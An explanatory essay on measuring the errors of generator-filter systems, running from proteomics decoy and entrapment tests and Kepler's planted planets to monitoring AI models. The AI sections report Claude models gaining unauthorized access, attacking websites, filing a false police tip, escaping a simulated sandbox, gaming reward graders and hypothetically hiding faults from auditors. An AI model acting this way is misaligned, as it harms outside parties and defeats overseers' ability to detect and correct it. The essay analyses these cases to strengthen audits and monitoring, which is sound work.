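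To estimate how many, the software adds a *decoy* for every real peptide, usually by shuffling or reversing its sequence. A match to a decoy is always wrong. If a wrong match is equally likely to land on a real peptide or a decoy, the number of decoys above a score cutoff is roughly the number of wrong peptides above it. The software looks for the lowest cutoff at which

(decoys above the cutoff + 1) / (real peptides above the cutoff)

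is no more than the chosen rate, and it reports only the real peptides. With 99 decoys and 10,000 real peptides, the estimate is 1%. He, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*, proved that the formula in common use did not strictly control the false discovery rate, but that a slightly modified one did for lists of peptides.

The guarantee fails if wrong matches land on real peptides more often than on decoys. Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification* that even popular methods often break the assumption that both are equally likely. If 60% of wrong matches landed on real peptides, 99 decoy matches would indicate about 149 errors instead of 99, and the true error rate would be 1.5% instead of 1%.

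The imbalance is hard to measure. Kong and colleagues searched for chemically altered peptides in a database that lacked the altered forms, so every match should have been wrong. They reported that 86% to 90% of the matches were to real peptides. In *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control in proteomics*, Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024) repeated the analysis with a different method and got 53% to 56%. They considered this bias too small to show that the estimate fails.

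### When the software learns from the decoys

Many programs use machine learning to re-rank the matches before they estimate the error rate. One of the most popular, Percolator, learns to separate real peptides from decoys. The decoys then serve both as training examples of wrong matches and as the measure of how many wrong matches remain. If the program learns to recognize particular decoys, it will rank those lower and leave the wrong peptides where they were. A list with 100 wrong peptides might then contain 50 decoys instead of 100, which would halve the estimated error rate without removing any errors.

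Percolator is meant to prevent this by training on two thirds of the spectra at a time and scoring the remaining third. But one peptide can produce many spectra, and Freestone and colleagues point out that some may be in the training part and others in the part being scored. The program can therefore score a decoy that was already labelled in its training data.

In tests on a mixture of 18 known proteins, Percolator and a similar program, PeptideProphet, both consistently exceeded the error rate they claimed. At a claimed 1%, the worst result for PeptideProphet's score was 2.72%, and the default settings of a package built around it raised that to 9.95%. When the researchers analysed the experiment's nine runs separately, which reduced the repetition, Percolator's excess shrank greatly, which supports their diagnosis that repetition was the cause. PeptideProphet's excess grew, so it probably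 has a different problem. With only 18 proteins, the experiment shows that the estimates can fail but not how badly they fail on ordinary samples.

The remedy is to use different decoys for training and for estimating errors. A method called RESET picks some decoys at random for training and hides the labels of the others until it estimates the errors. *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (2024) proves that this controls the false discovery rate. When Freestone, Käll and colleagues (2025) applied RESET to Percolator in *How to Train a Postprocessor for Tandem Mass Spectrometry Proteomics Database Search*, they typically lost only a few discoveries.

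### Entrapment

Outsiders can test a claimed error rate without knowing how the software works. In an *entrapment* test, they add false peptides to the database without labeling them as false. These may be shuffled sequences or come from a species that can't be in the sample, such as a plant when the sample is human. The software can identify its own decoys, but it treats the entrapment peptides as real, so any it reports are errors.

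Suppose the testers add as many entrapment peptides as there were original ones, and the software reports 10,000 peptides at a claimed 1%. If 60 of these are entrapment peptides, at least 0.6% of the list is wrong. Some of the original peptides on the list are also wrong, but the testers can't see which. If wrong matches are equally likely to land on either kind, there are about 60 of those too, and the total is 1.2%. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, give the general formulas. Write E for the number of entrapment peptides reported, T for the number of original peptides reported and r for the number of entrapment entries per original entry in the database. Then

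lower estimate = E / (T + E)

upper estimate = E × (1 + 1/r) / (T + E)

A tool passes if the upper estimate is below the claimed rate and fails if the lower estimate is above it:

| Entrapment peptides among 10,000 reported | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Is the claimed 1% valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.8% | Yes |
| 60 | 0.6% | 1.2% | Inconclusive |
| 120 | 1.2% | 2.4% | No |

The upper estimate tends to be too high because original peptides that are in the sample can't be false discoveries, which leaves fewer original than entrapment entries for wrong matches. Wen and colleagues therefore also propose a tighter estimate that pairs each original peptide with its own shuffled version. If both members of a pair are wrong, either is equally likely to score higher.

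In the inconclusive case, suppose that 30 of the 60 entrapment peptides have a partner below the cutoff, two have a partner that passed with a lower score, and 28 have a partner that passed with a higher score. The testers assume that a wrong original peptide passed alone as often as an entrapment peptide did, which adds 30 errors. They also assume that the two pairs in which both peptides passed and the entrapment peptide scored higher have two counterparts with the order reversed. This adds four errors, because the original peptide is wrong in all four pairs. The total is 60 + 30 + 4 = 94 errors, or 0.94%, and the tool passes.

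Most earlier entrapment studies used the method wrongly. Of the 17 that Wen and colleagues reviewed, only three used an estimate that could show a tool controlled its error rate. A common mistake was to pass a tool because its lower estimate was small. By that standard, a tool with 90 entrapment peptides in the example would pass at 0.9%, although its true error rate could be 1.8%.

### Tools that claimed 1%

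The results depended on how the spectrometer collected the data. In the older approach, data-dependent acquisition, the spectrometer selects peptides and breaks them up one at a time. In data-independent acquisition, it breaks up everything within a range of masses at once, so a single spectrum can mix fragments of many peptides. Wen and colleagues found that well-established tools for the older approach generally passed.

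They then tested three tools for the newer approach, DIA-NN and Spectronaut on ten data sets and EncyclopeDIA on four. None controlled the rate consistently. Three of the data sets show the range, with the lower estimate and the tighter upper estimate at a claimed 1%:

| Tool and level | Yeast | Human cell sample | Single cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN, peptides | 0.6–1.0% | 0.9–1.7% | 2.3–4.7% |
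| DIA-NN, proteins | 1.2–1.4% | 2.1–2.6% | 2.0–3.5% |
| EncyclopeDIA, peptides | 0.4–0.8% | 0.7–1.2% | Not tested |
| EncyclopeDIA, proteins | 4.3–5.2% | 6.7–9.1% | Not tested |
| Spectronaut, peptides | 0.8–1.5% | 0.7–1.3% | 3.8–7.6% |
| Spectronaut, proteins | 1.3–1.6% | 2.0–3.0% | 3.0–5.6% |

Across all the data sets, the tools failed 21 of 24 tests on proteins and passed none. On peptides, they passed two and failed two, and the other 20 were inconclusive. The inconclusive results are not very alarming, since the upper estimate never exceeded 1.7%. But a biologist who trusted EncyclopeDIA's 1% error rate for proteins could have had seven to nine times as many errors as expected.

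On the single-cell data, DIA-NN reported 48.3% more peptides than it would have with a cutoff that brought the upper estimate of the error rate down to 1%. The estimated error rate for the full list was still below 5%. Wrong and right matches are mixed together near the cutoff, so removing a few percent of errors would have meant giving up about a third of the list. This inflation also distorts comparisons between tools, because a tool that underestimates its errors reports more discoveries at a claimed 1% error rate and can look like the better one.

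Later steps can add errors that the original estimate doesn't cover. When some tools find a peptide in one run, they also look for it in the other runs and accept weaker evidence there. In *Scoring information integration with statistical quality control enhanced cross-run analysis*, which used plant peptides for entrapment, all the tools had well-calibrated error rates before this step. Afterwards, DIA-NN's error rate was nearly three times as high. *Improved Detection of Differentially Abundant Proteins through FDR-Control of Peptide-Identity-Propagation* describes a method that estimates the errors from this step. On data that imitated single cells, at a claimed error rate of 1%, the method's actual rate was 1.0% and another tool's was 3.4%.

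### The charge of circular reasoning

Critics have objected to using shuffled entrapment peptides to test a tool whose decoys are also shuffled. If shuffled sequences attract fewer wrong matches than real ones, the tool and the test will both underestimate the error rate. Wen and colleagues attribute this objection to Madej and Lam, who accept in *On the use of tandem mass spectra* (2024) that entrapment databases can be reasonable in some implementations.

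Wen and colleagues agree that the criticism has some merit but reply that the tool and the test often use the sequences differently. For example, Percolator can learn from the decoy labels but has no access to the entrapment labels, so the test can expose that flaw. The lower estimate requires only that the entrapment peptides are absent from the sample. This answer is convincing for the tools that failed, because the errors counted against them are certainly errors. It is weaker for the tools that passed, because the upper estimate depends on shuffled peptides receiving their share of wrong matches. Wen and colleagues found similar results with plant peptides for several of the older tools, which strengthens their answer, but they concede that neither shuffled nor plant peptides reproduce errors caused by two different peptides with nearly the same spectrum.

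Peptides from other species may resemble the sample's peptides too closely or turn up as contamination. Biognosys' poster *Systematic Assessment of Entrapment Approaches in DIA Proteomics FDR Validation* warns that a badly built entrapment set can make a tool look worse or better than it is. Biognosys has an interest in the matter because it makes Spectronaut, but the point is sound. The method is spreading despite these disputes. ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment*, a public benchmark still at an early stage, now uses the same two estimates to label tools valid, inconclusive or invalid.

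### Planted planets

Astronomers have used planted signals to measure both kinds of error in one automated filter. NASA's Kepler telescope watched about 200,000 stars over four years for the slight, regular dimming caused by a planet passing in front of its star. A search program found 32,534 possible signals, and a second program, the Robovetter, accepted 4,034 of them as planet candidates (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017, *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*). Most of the stars are too dim, and the planets too small, for astronomers to confirm the candidates directly.

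To measure recall, which astronomers call completeness, the team added artificial planets to the telescope's images. The Robovetter accepted 85.2% of those that the search program had found. The team separately counted the ones that the search program missed. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that the Robovetter's checks for signals that don't look like a passing planet wrongly rejected about 12% of the artificial planets, and those for pairs of stars that eclipse each other wrongly rejected about 1.3%.

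To measure precision, or reliability, the team needed data with realistic noise but no planets. They made one set by turning the brightness records upside down, so a planet's dimming became a brightening, which the search program ignores. They made another by rearranging the years of data, so the regular dips of real planets no longer lined up. The Robovetter wrongly accepted 119 of the 28,735 false alarms in these sets, or 0.4%. In the real data it had rejected 28,500 signals. If it accepted false alarms at the same rate there, about 119 of the 4,034 candidates were noise, which gives a reliability of 97%.

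The result was much worse than that average for weak signals with orbital periods of 200 to 500 days, the range that includes planets like Earth. The Robovetter still rejected 98.8% of the simulated false alarms, but reliability was only about 37%. Real planets of this kind are rare in the data, and the Robovetter rejected roughly 50 signals for every one it accepted, so even the small share of false alarms it accepted outnumbered the real planets. Around Sun-like stars, completeness for such planets was 76.7% and reliability was 50.5%.

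The 37% reliability estimate also depends on the type of test data. With only the inverted data, the Robovetter rejected 98.5% of the false alarms and estimated reliability was 24%. With only the rearranged data, the figures were 99.1% and 51%. Inversion preserves an image fault that recurs about once a year and is difficult to reject, while rearranging the data produces too few examples of it. Neither set reproduces every kind of noise, and Thompson and colleagues think the true reliability is probably between the two estimates.

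The team used the same simulated data to help set the Robovetter's thresholds, as *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) also notes. This resembles training on the decoys and could make the measured figures too favourable. The risk is smaller than with a flexible learning program, because the Robovetter has a limited number of thresholds and the team adjusted the final ones by hand, partly using confirmed planets. Two more rearrangements of the data, made after the analysis, would allow a fresh test.

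Once astronomers know a filter's reliability and completeness, they can correct the planet count for its errors without changing the filter. They multiply the number of candidates by reliability and divide by completeness. When Thompson and colleagues tried stricter and looser cutoffs for the weak, long-period signals, the corrected count stayed nearly the same. The correction works only if planted and real signals go through an identical process, which is why *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) calls automated vetting critical.

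### Planting candidates in a generator-filter

In the running example, auditors could add 100 known good candidates to the filter's input. If 90 pass, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 95%. Since reviewers found 90 good candidates on the shortlist, the generator probably produced between 95 and 108 good candidates, and the filter discarded between 5 and 18 of them. An audit of 300 discards that found no good candidates could only rule out that the filter had discarded more than 89. With 400 planted candidates and the same pass rate, the confidence interval would narrow to about 87% to 93%.

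Planted bad candidates are a poor way to measure precision when good candidates are rare. The filter in the example rejects 90% of bad candidates, and the Kepler calculation would put its precision at 8%, which is about right. But the calculation would give 18% if the auditors measured the rejection rate as 91%, and an impossible negative figure if they measured it as 89%. Where people can judge the candidates, as they can with most proofs and software flaws, reviewing a sample of the shortlist is more accurate. Planted bad candidates are more useful for measuring how many errors the reviewers themselves accept.

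Testing the filter with planted candidates works only if they resemble real ones. Good candidates from earlier shortlists are convenient, but the filter has already passed them once, so it will probably pass them again and its recall will look too high. Proofs written by people avoid that problem, but a language model may treat them differently from its own. The ideal source is a random sample of the generator's output that experts have graded. But if only 1% of candidates are good, the experts would have to read about 10,000 to find 100 good ones.

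Measured recall also depends on the mix of easy and hard candidates. Suppose the filter passes 95% of conventional good proofs and 45% of unusual ones. Measured recall will be 90% if a tenth of the planted proofs are unusual, but actual recall will be only 70% if half of the generator's good proofs are unusual. Auditors can limit this problem by reporting results for each type separately, as the Kepler team did for different orbits.

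The planted candidates also have to stay secret. A developer who knows them can adjust the filter until they pass, and published ones may end up in a model's training data. A language model that hasn't seen them may still behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Auditors should set the cutoff before they add the planted candidates. Otherwise, if the filter passes a fixed number, say the top 500, 90 planted candidates that pass would push 90 real ones off the list.

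Finally, a test covers only the kinds of error that the auditors thought to include. The Kepler reliability figures account for noise but not for eclipsing pairs of stars, which can also look like planets. If auditors had tested Aletheia's checker only on proofs with logical gaps, they would have learned nothing about its 50 valid answers to unintended versions of the Erdős problems. To measure that weakness, they would have had to plant correct proofs of the wrong statement.

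## What changes when the system looks for faults in AI models?

Developers also use AI models to find faults in AI models, such as dishonesty, cheating on tests or getting around restrictions. A candidate is then a possible fault, such as a transcript where a model may have broken a rule, and a good candidate is a real fault. If the filter rejects real faults, the model looks safer than it is, whereas a drug company whose filter rejects good candidates loses some drugs. If the filter rejects all the real faults, the shortlist is empty, as it would be for a model with no faults.

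Generator-filters appear in three parts of this work:

| Use | Who generates | Who filters | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audits | One model writes test scenarios and acts them out with the model under test | Another model, or the same one, scores the transcripts | Scores, written recaps and some transcripts |
| Monitoring | The developer's models, in the course of their work | Classifiers and a model that reads transcripts | The transcripts that were flagged |
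| Alignment research | Models that propose and test training methods | Test scores, often from a model acting as judge | The methods and results the models report |

### Tests that models write and score

An automated audit starts with a short seed instruction, such as finding out whether a model will hide a safety problem from customers. An auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the people in it, and invents the output of any software the model under test tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's report on its summer 2025 models included an auditor of this kind, with a judge that also wrote a summary (Anthropic, 2025).

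The auditor is a generator, so the audit can find only faults that appear in the situations it tries. The judge can then miss some of those faults, and this may be more likely if the judge comes from the same family as the model under test, because of self-preference and shared errors.

Developers can check a judge by having people score the same transcripts, but a high rate of agreement may mean little. If 1% of transcripts contain a fault, a judge that calls every transcript clean will agree with careful human readers 99% of the time and find no faults. It is more useful to measure the share of faulty transcripts that the judge catches, but a random sample of 200 would contain only about two faulty transcripts, too few to estimate that share reliably.

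Another way to check an audit is to run it on a model that is known to be bad. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment close to this. Researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments, which are tasks a model practices on to earn rewards, where it was possible to earn the reward by cheating. They then tested the model in simulated scenarios in which another language model made up the results of its actions. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), attacked simulated outside systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

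So the scenarios can reveal this kind of misbehavior when it is blatant, but a model trained on 80 cheatable tasks is an easy planted candidate to detect. The scenarios may be much worse at revealing a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, or only in settings that nobody simulated.

### Which transcripts do people read?

Anthropic also runs automated monitors over its models' internal work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these monitors pass people about 50 trajectories a week, each a record of everything a model did on a task. If each takes half an hour to read, that is 25 hours of reading a week. Like any shortlist, the 50 don't show how many problems the monitors didn't flag.

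A search by Anthropic in the summer of 2026 is rare evidence of what such a filter can miss. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs.

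Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the incidents by using an AI agent to search for tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts of tests in which Claude also had access. Staff noticed these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

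Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude's review of those turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The four known incidents worked a little like planted candidates, and the scan found all four, but that result is compatible with a recall as low as 47%. The scan's designers also already knew about the incidents, and all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the scan would find incidents of a different kind. The first scan is probably the safer of the two filters, since a model can hardly attack a website without leaving an address in the transcript. The second relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct 9.2 million times.

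A monitor also can't flag what it never receives. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample of transcripts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists another gap that the company disclosed in August. In one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted. According to ai.rud.is, a classifier guarding against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed.

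Human reviewers sometimes make the filtering worse by dismissing real faults. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for training environments that reward cheating, and staff decide what to do about each flag. During a freeze of roughly a month in spring 2026, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for various problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say how many times this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

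### A false tip to the police

Finding a fault late can be almost as bad as missing it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behavior on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

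Anthropic calls the impact minimal and considers the behavior much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of the cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A monitor that finds every incident two months later has a recall of 100%, but by then detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead. Recall for such monitors should therefore include a time limit, for example by counting only incidents that reach a person within a day.

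The October account covers the cases Anthropic had identified by then. Like OpenAI's ten mathematical results, it is a shortlist, and readers can't use it to calculate how often Claude does such things.

### Research on alignment

In the third use, models propose and test *alignment* methods, which are ways of training a model to behave as its developers intend. According to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), Claude fixed all ten failures in one such exercise and tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. If that means it tried to cheat in 2.4% of separate runs, a project of 100 runs has a 91% chance of including at least one attempt. As with the coding agents that broke the rules, picking the best-scoring runs could favor those in which the model cheated.

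A success rate of ten out of ten also depends on what counts as fixed. A method that teaches a model to pass the test for a fault gets the same score as one that removes the fault. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies publish. Cotra adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Lean, which mathematicians can use to check a model's proof, so a larger share of the judging falls to other models and to people who read what the models report.

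A bad method that passes may also weaken later checks. If a developer uses it to train the next model, and that model then judges the next round of research, the fault can persist, as blind spots did in the simulated lender's retraining.

Models already do a good deal of AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. The figure doesn't show how much of that work concerns alignment.

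### METR's review of the risk report

Developers combine evidence from audits and monitoring into an overall judgment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Part of the argument is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behavior without Anthropic knowing.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capabilities won't hold for long, since the next models will be more capable.

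METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is the recall problem again, since a developer learns little from a clean result if the assessment misses most faults. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden fault, and the assessment always clears a sound model. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the assessment would catch the fault 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would catch the fault 20% of the time.

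Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore saw a favorable selection of the evidence.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For a separate assessment of how far AI is speeding up AI research, METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

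Anthropic's report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may well catch mistakes in the argument, but it can't do much about METR's main doubt, because a model with a hidden fault could write the same review as a model without one.

### Accidental errors and motivated ones

In the examples so far, the filter's errors could all be accidents. Auditors who believe they are can save a lot of time by checking mainly the candidates that scored just below the cutoff, because faults missed by accident often score in that range.

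Suppose that ten of the 8,920 discards in the running example are now real faults, and that eight of the ten are among the 1,000 highest-scoring discards. Auditors who read those 1,000 will find eight faults in 500 hours. If they read 1,000 discards at random instead, they will find about one. To find eight by sampling at random, they would have to read about 7,100 discards, which would take more than 3,500 hours, or about seven times as long.

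Now suppose that the filter gives its lowest scores to the faults that would lead people to retrain or restrict it. The two audits then look like this:

| Which 1,000 discards people read | Faults found if errors are accidental | Faults found if the filter hides them at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring | 8 | 0 |
| A random sample | About 1 | About 1 |

The audit guided by scores finds nothing in the second case, so the auditors conclude that the filter is excellent. The random audit works equally well in both cases. By the rule of three, a clean random sample of 1,000 leaves at most about 27 faults, regardless of where the filter put them. Auditors can also split their time, reading 500 items chosen by score and 500 chosen at random, but only the random half supports the guarantee, and a clean result there leaves at most about 53 faults.

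Even a random audit needs a complete record that the system can't alter. Anthropic describes test scenarios in which agents altered records or mislabeled a transcript. People also have to read the transcripts themselves, since a summary from the model under suspicion could be persuasive and wrong.

One fair objection to the second case is that there is limited evidence so far for such motives. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Reviewers from METR and another team at Anthropic endorsed the report's overall risk estimate, though both questioned parts of the evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers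 most current language models pretty well aligned but worries about later ones. The incidents of 2026 are also consistent with this objection. Anthropic's preliminary explanation was that the models reasoned their way into still believing they were in a simulation and were reckless in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which involves a plan to mislead auditors.

The weakness of this reply is that much of the evidence comes from the kind of assessment METR doubts. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because some models say they suspect they are being tested.

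Training can also produce faults that are neither accidental nor motivated, and this has already happened. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic rolled back three days of training. The model need not have had a hidden goal, because training had rewarded whatever got past the grader and the model produced more of it. Faults that arise this way will tend to score well with a similar grader, so an audit guided by that grader's scores could miss them just as it would miss deliberate concealment. This seems to me a better reason to sample at random today than the possibility of deliberate concealment.

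Assuming the worst is practical for common faults. If Anthropic's staff read 50 random trajectories a week in addition to the 50 that the monitors choose, they would spend 50 hours a week reading instead of 25. If they found no faults in the 2,600 random trajectories they read over a year, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one trajectory in 870 contains a fault that a reader would recognize. Reading random trajectories would therefore expose a widespread habit, such as the notes to the reviewer.

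It would not expose a rare disaster. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one trajectory in a million contains a serious fault, people would have to read three million of them and find nothing. At half an hour each, that is 1.5 million hours, or about 750 years of full-time work for one person.

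## Which independent checks are needed, and what do they cost?

Reading can't rule out faults that rare, but a few hundred expert reviews can expose a bad filter or a careless reviewer if people spend them in the right places. Six checks, in this order, would catch most of the errors described so far:

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep every candidate and its score | Failed attempts that nobody reported | Good candidates that the generator never proposed |
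| 2. Fix the success criterion beforehand | A standard that moved to fit the results | A criterion that was wrong from the start |
| 3. Review random candidates from every score band, including the discards | Good candidates that the filter rejects | Rare faults, and whatever the reviewers misjudge |
| 4. Hide items with known answers in the reviewers' queue | Reviewers who accept bad items or reject good ones | Kinds of mistake that the hidden items don't contain |
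| 5. Apply a filter of different origin | Errors peculiar to the first filter | Errors that both filters make |
| 6. Confirm the survivors by experiment, proof or replication | Candidates that only looked right | Good candidates lost earlier, or a test of the wrong claim |

The first two steps take almost no effort, but nobody can do them afterwards. Reviewers who set the criterion after seeing the results can choose whichever one gives the better figure, which in the Erdős run was 31.5% rather than 6.5%. A sentence written in advance would have settled which figure counted.

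In the third step, reviewers should get shortlisted and discarded items in one shuffled queue, without the scores. A reviewer who knows an item was discarded will expect it to be bad, and people tend to miss what they don't expect.

The fourth step can work with few hidden items. Suppose auditors slip 40 known bad items into the queue, which adds 20 hours of review at 30 minutes each, and the reviewers accept eight of them. Their error rate on bad items is then about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 36%. Among 300 items from the running example's shortlist, 25 are good and 275 bad, so if the reviewers accept all the good ones, only 20% to 50% of what they accept will be good. That range is wide, but even its upper end is too low for anyone to act on these verdicts without a further test.

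### Dividing 500 reviews

Suppose the experts have time for 500 reviews, or 250 hours. As in the earlier case of accidental errors, eight of the ten good discards are among the 1,000 that scored highest. One reasonable division is:

| Group | Candidates | Good | Reviews | Good ones in the sample, on average | Candidates that each review stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 1,080 | 90 | 300 | 25 | 3.6 |
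| Discards near the cutoff | 1,000 | 8 | 100 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Other discards | 7,920 | 2 | 100 | 0.03 | 79.2 |

Auditors multiply the number of good candidates they find in each group by that group's value in the last column, then add the results to get a *stratified estimate* of the number of good candidates in the whole pool. If they find 25, 1 and 0, the estimate is 90 + 10 + 0 = 100, which happens to equal the true number.

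The estimate is also right on average, but one audit can miss by a lot. If a group has N candidates, a share p of them good, and n reviews, it contributes

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n

to the variance. The three groups contribute about 215, 71 and 156, for a standard error of 21, so most audits would put the total somewhere between 60 and 140. The other discards contribute over a third of the variance although they contain only two good candidates. There is a 2.5% chance that the sample includes one of them, and that would add 79 to the estimate.

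Auditors who don't know the true shares have to put their own results into the formula, which then gives a variance of zero for any group where they found nothing good. The rule of three better reflects the remaining uncertainty. If 100 draws from the other discards are all bad, up to 238 of those discards could still be good. If one of 100 draws near the cutoff is good, up to about 47 discards there could be good. Recall would be only 24% if both limits were reached.

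Other divisions trade knowledge of the shortlist for knowledge of the discards:

| Reviews of shortlist / near cutoff / other discards | Good candidates found, on average | Standard error for the 90 on the shortlist | Most good ones among other discards if the sample has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 0 / 0 | 42 | 10 | No limit |
| 300 / 100 / 100 | 26 | 15 | 238 |
| 200 / 100 / 200 | 18 | 19 | 119 |
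| 100 / 100 / 300 | 9 | 28 | 79 |

Using every review on the shortlist finds the most good candidates and gives the best estimate of precision. But the result would be the same for the much worse filter described at the start. Reviewing 200 discards would turn up about 18 of the 810 good candidates that filter held back, if they were spread evenly among the discards.

The standard error is smallest when each group gets reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts, √(p(1 − p)). Here that means 291, 87 and 122 reviews, close to the first division. Auditors don't know each group's p in advance, but they can estimate it roughly from a small first sample.

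Reviewers' mistakes matter far more among the discards than on the shortlist. If they wrongly accept just one of the 100 other discards, the estimate rises by 79. Every discard that a reviewer calls good should therefore get a second opinion or a physical test before anyone extrapolates from it. This costs little because reviewers call so few discards good.

### Degrees of independence

Checks differ in how much they share with the system that made the candidates, and so in what their approval can support:

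| Check | What it shares with the generator | Claim that its approval can support |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new prompt | Training, knowledge and most blind spots | The model still accepts the answer when asked differently |
| Another model from the same developer | Much of the training, often some favouritism | The answer doesn't depend on one model's quirks |
| Another company's model | Much public data, and many errors on hard questions | Two developers' models find the answer plausible |
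| A method that works on different principles | Sometimes data or assumptions | The candidate survives a different kind of test |
| An expert who hasn't seen the system's verdict or argument | The field's conventions and common mistakes | A specialist found no error |
| A proof checker, or running the program | The formal statement or the test conditions | The stated theorem follows, or the program really crashes |
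| A physical test that another group repeats | Possibly the interpretation of the measurements | The effect is real under the conditions tested |

The order is only a rough guide, since even unrelated checks can make the same mistakes. The last two rows also apply to different questions, since researchers can't prove a theorem in a laboratory or use a proof to show that a drug works.

A checking model from a different developer can add little independence if it tends to approve the same images as the model that selected them. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model picked 20 chest X-rays from 1,000 generated ones, and Google's MedGemma then judged their technical quality using different grading criteria. MedGemma passed 19 of the 20, compared with 12 of 20 images drawn at random. With images from another generator, the figures were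 17 and eight.

Neither model could determine whether a patient had ever been X-rayed. Shahriyar and colleagues argue that this requires a record of where the image came from, and that inspecting the pixels cannot replace it.

The filter of different origin can be a conventional classifier instead of another large model. Basu and Chakraborty compared 28 ways of having language models select compounds from the HIV screen, half of which gave the models a random forest's scores. None did better than ranking by the forest's scores alone. The forest had a large advantage because it was trained on tens of thousands of compounds with known results, but a company with such data has the same advantage. A trained classifier also costs very little to run.

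### Conformal selection

A team with enough labelled candidates can also use them to set the filter's cutoff so that the false discovery rate stays below a level chosen in advance. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) showed how to do this with any scoring model, a method now known as *conformal selection*.

It needs a *calibration set*, which is a set of candidates whose quality people have already established and which the scoring model did not learn from. In its simplest form, the *conformal p-value* of a new candidate is

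p = (1 + number of bad calibration candidates that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

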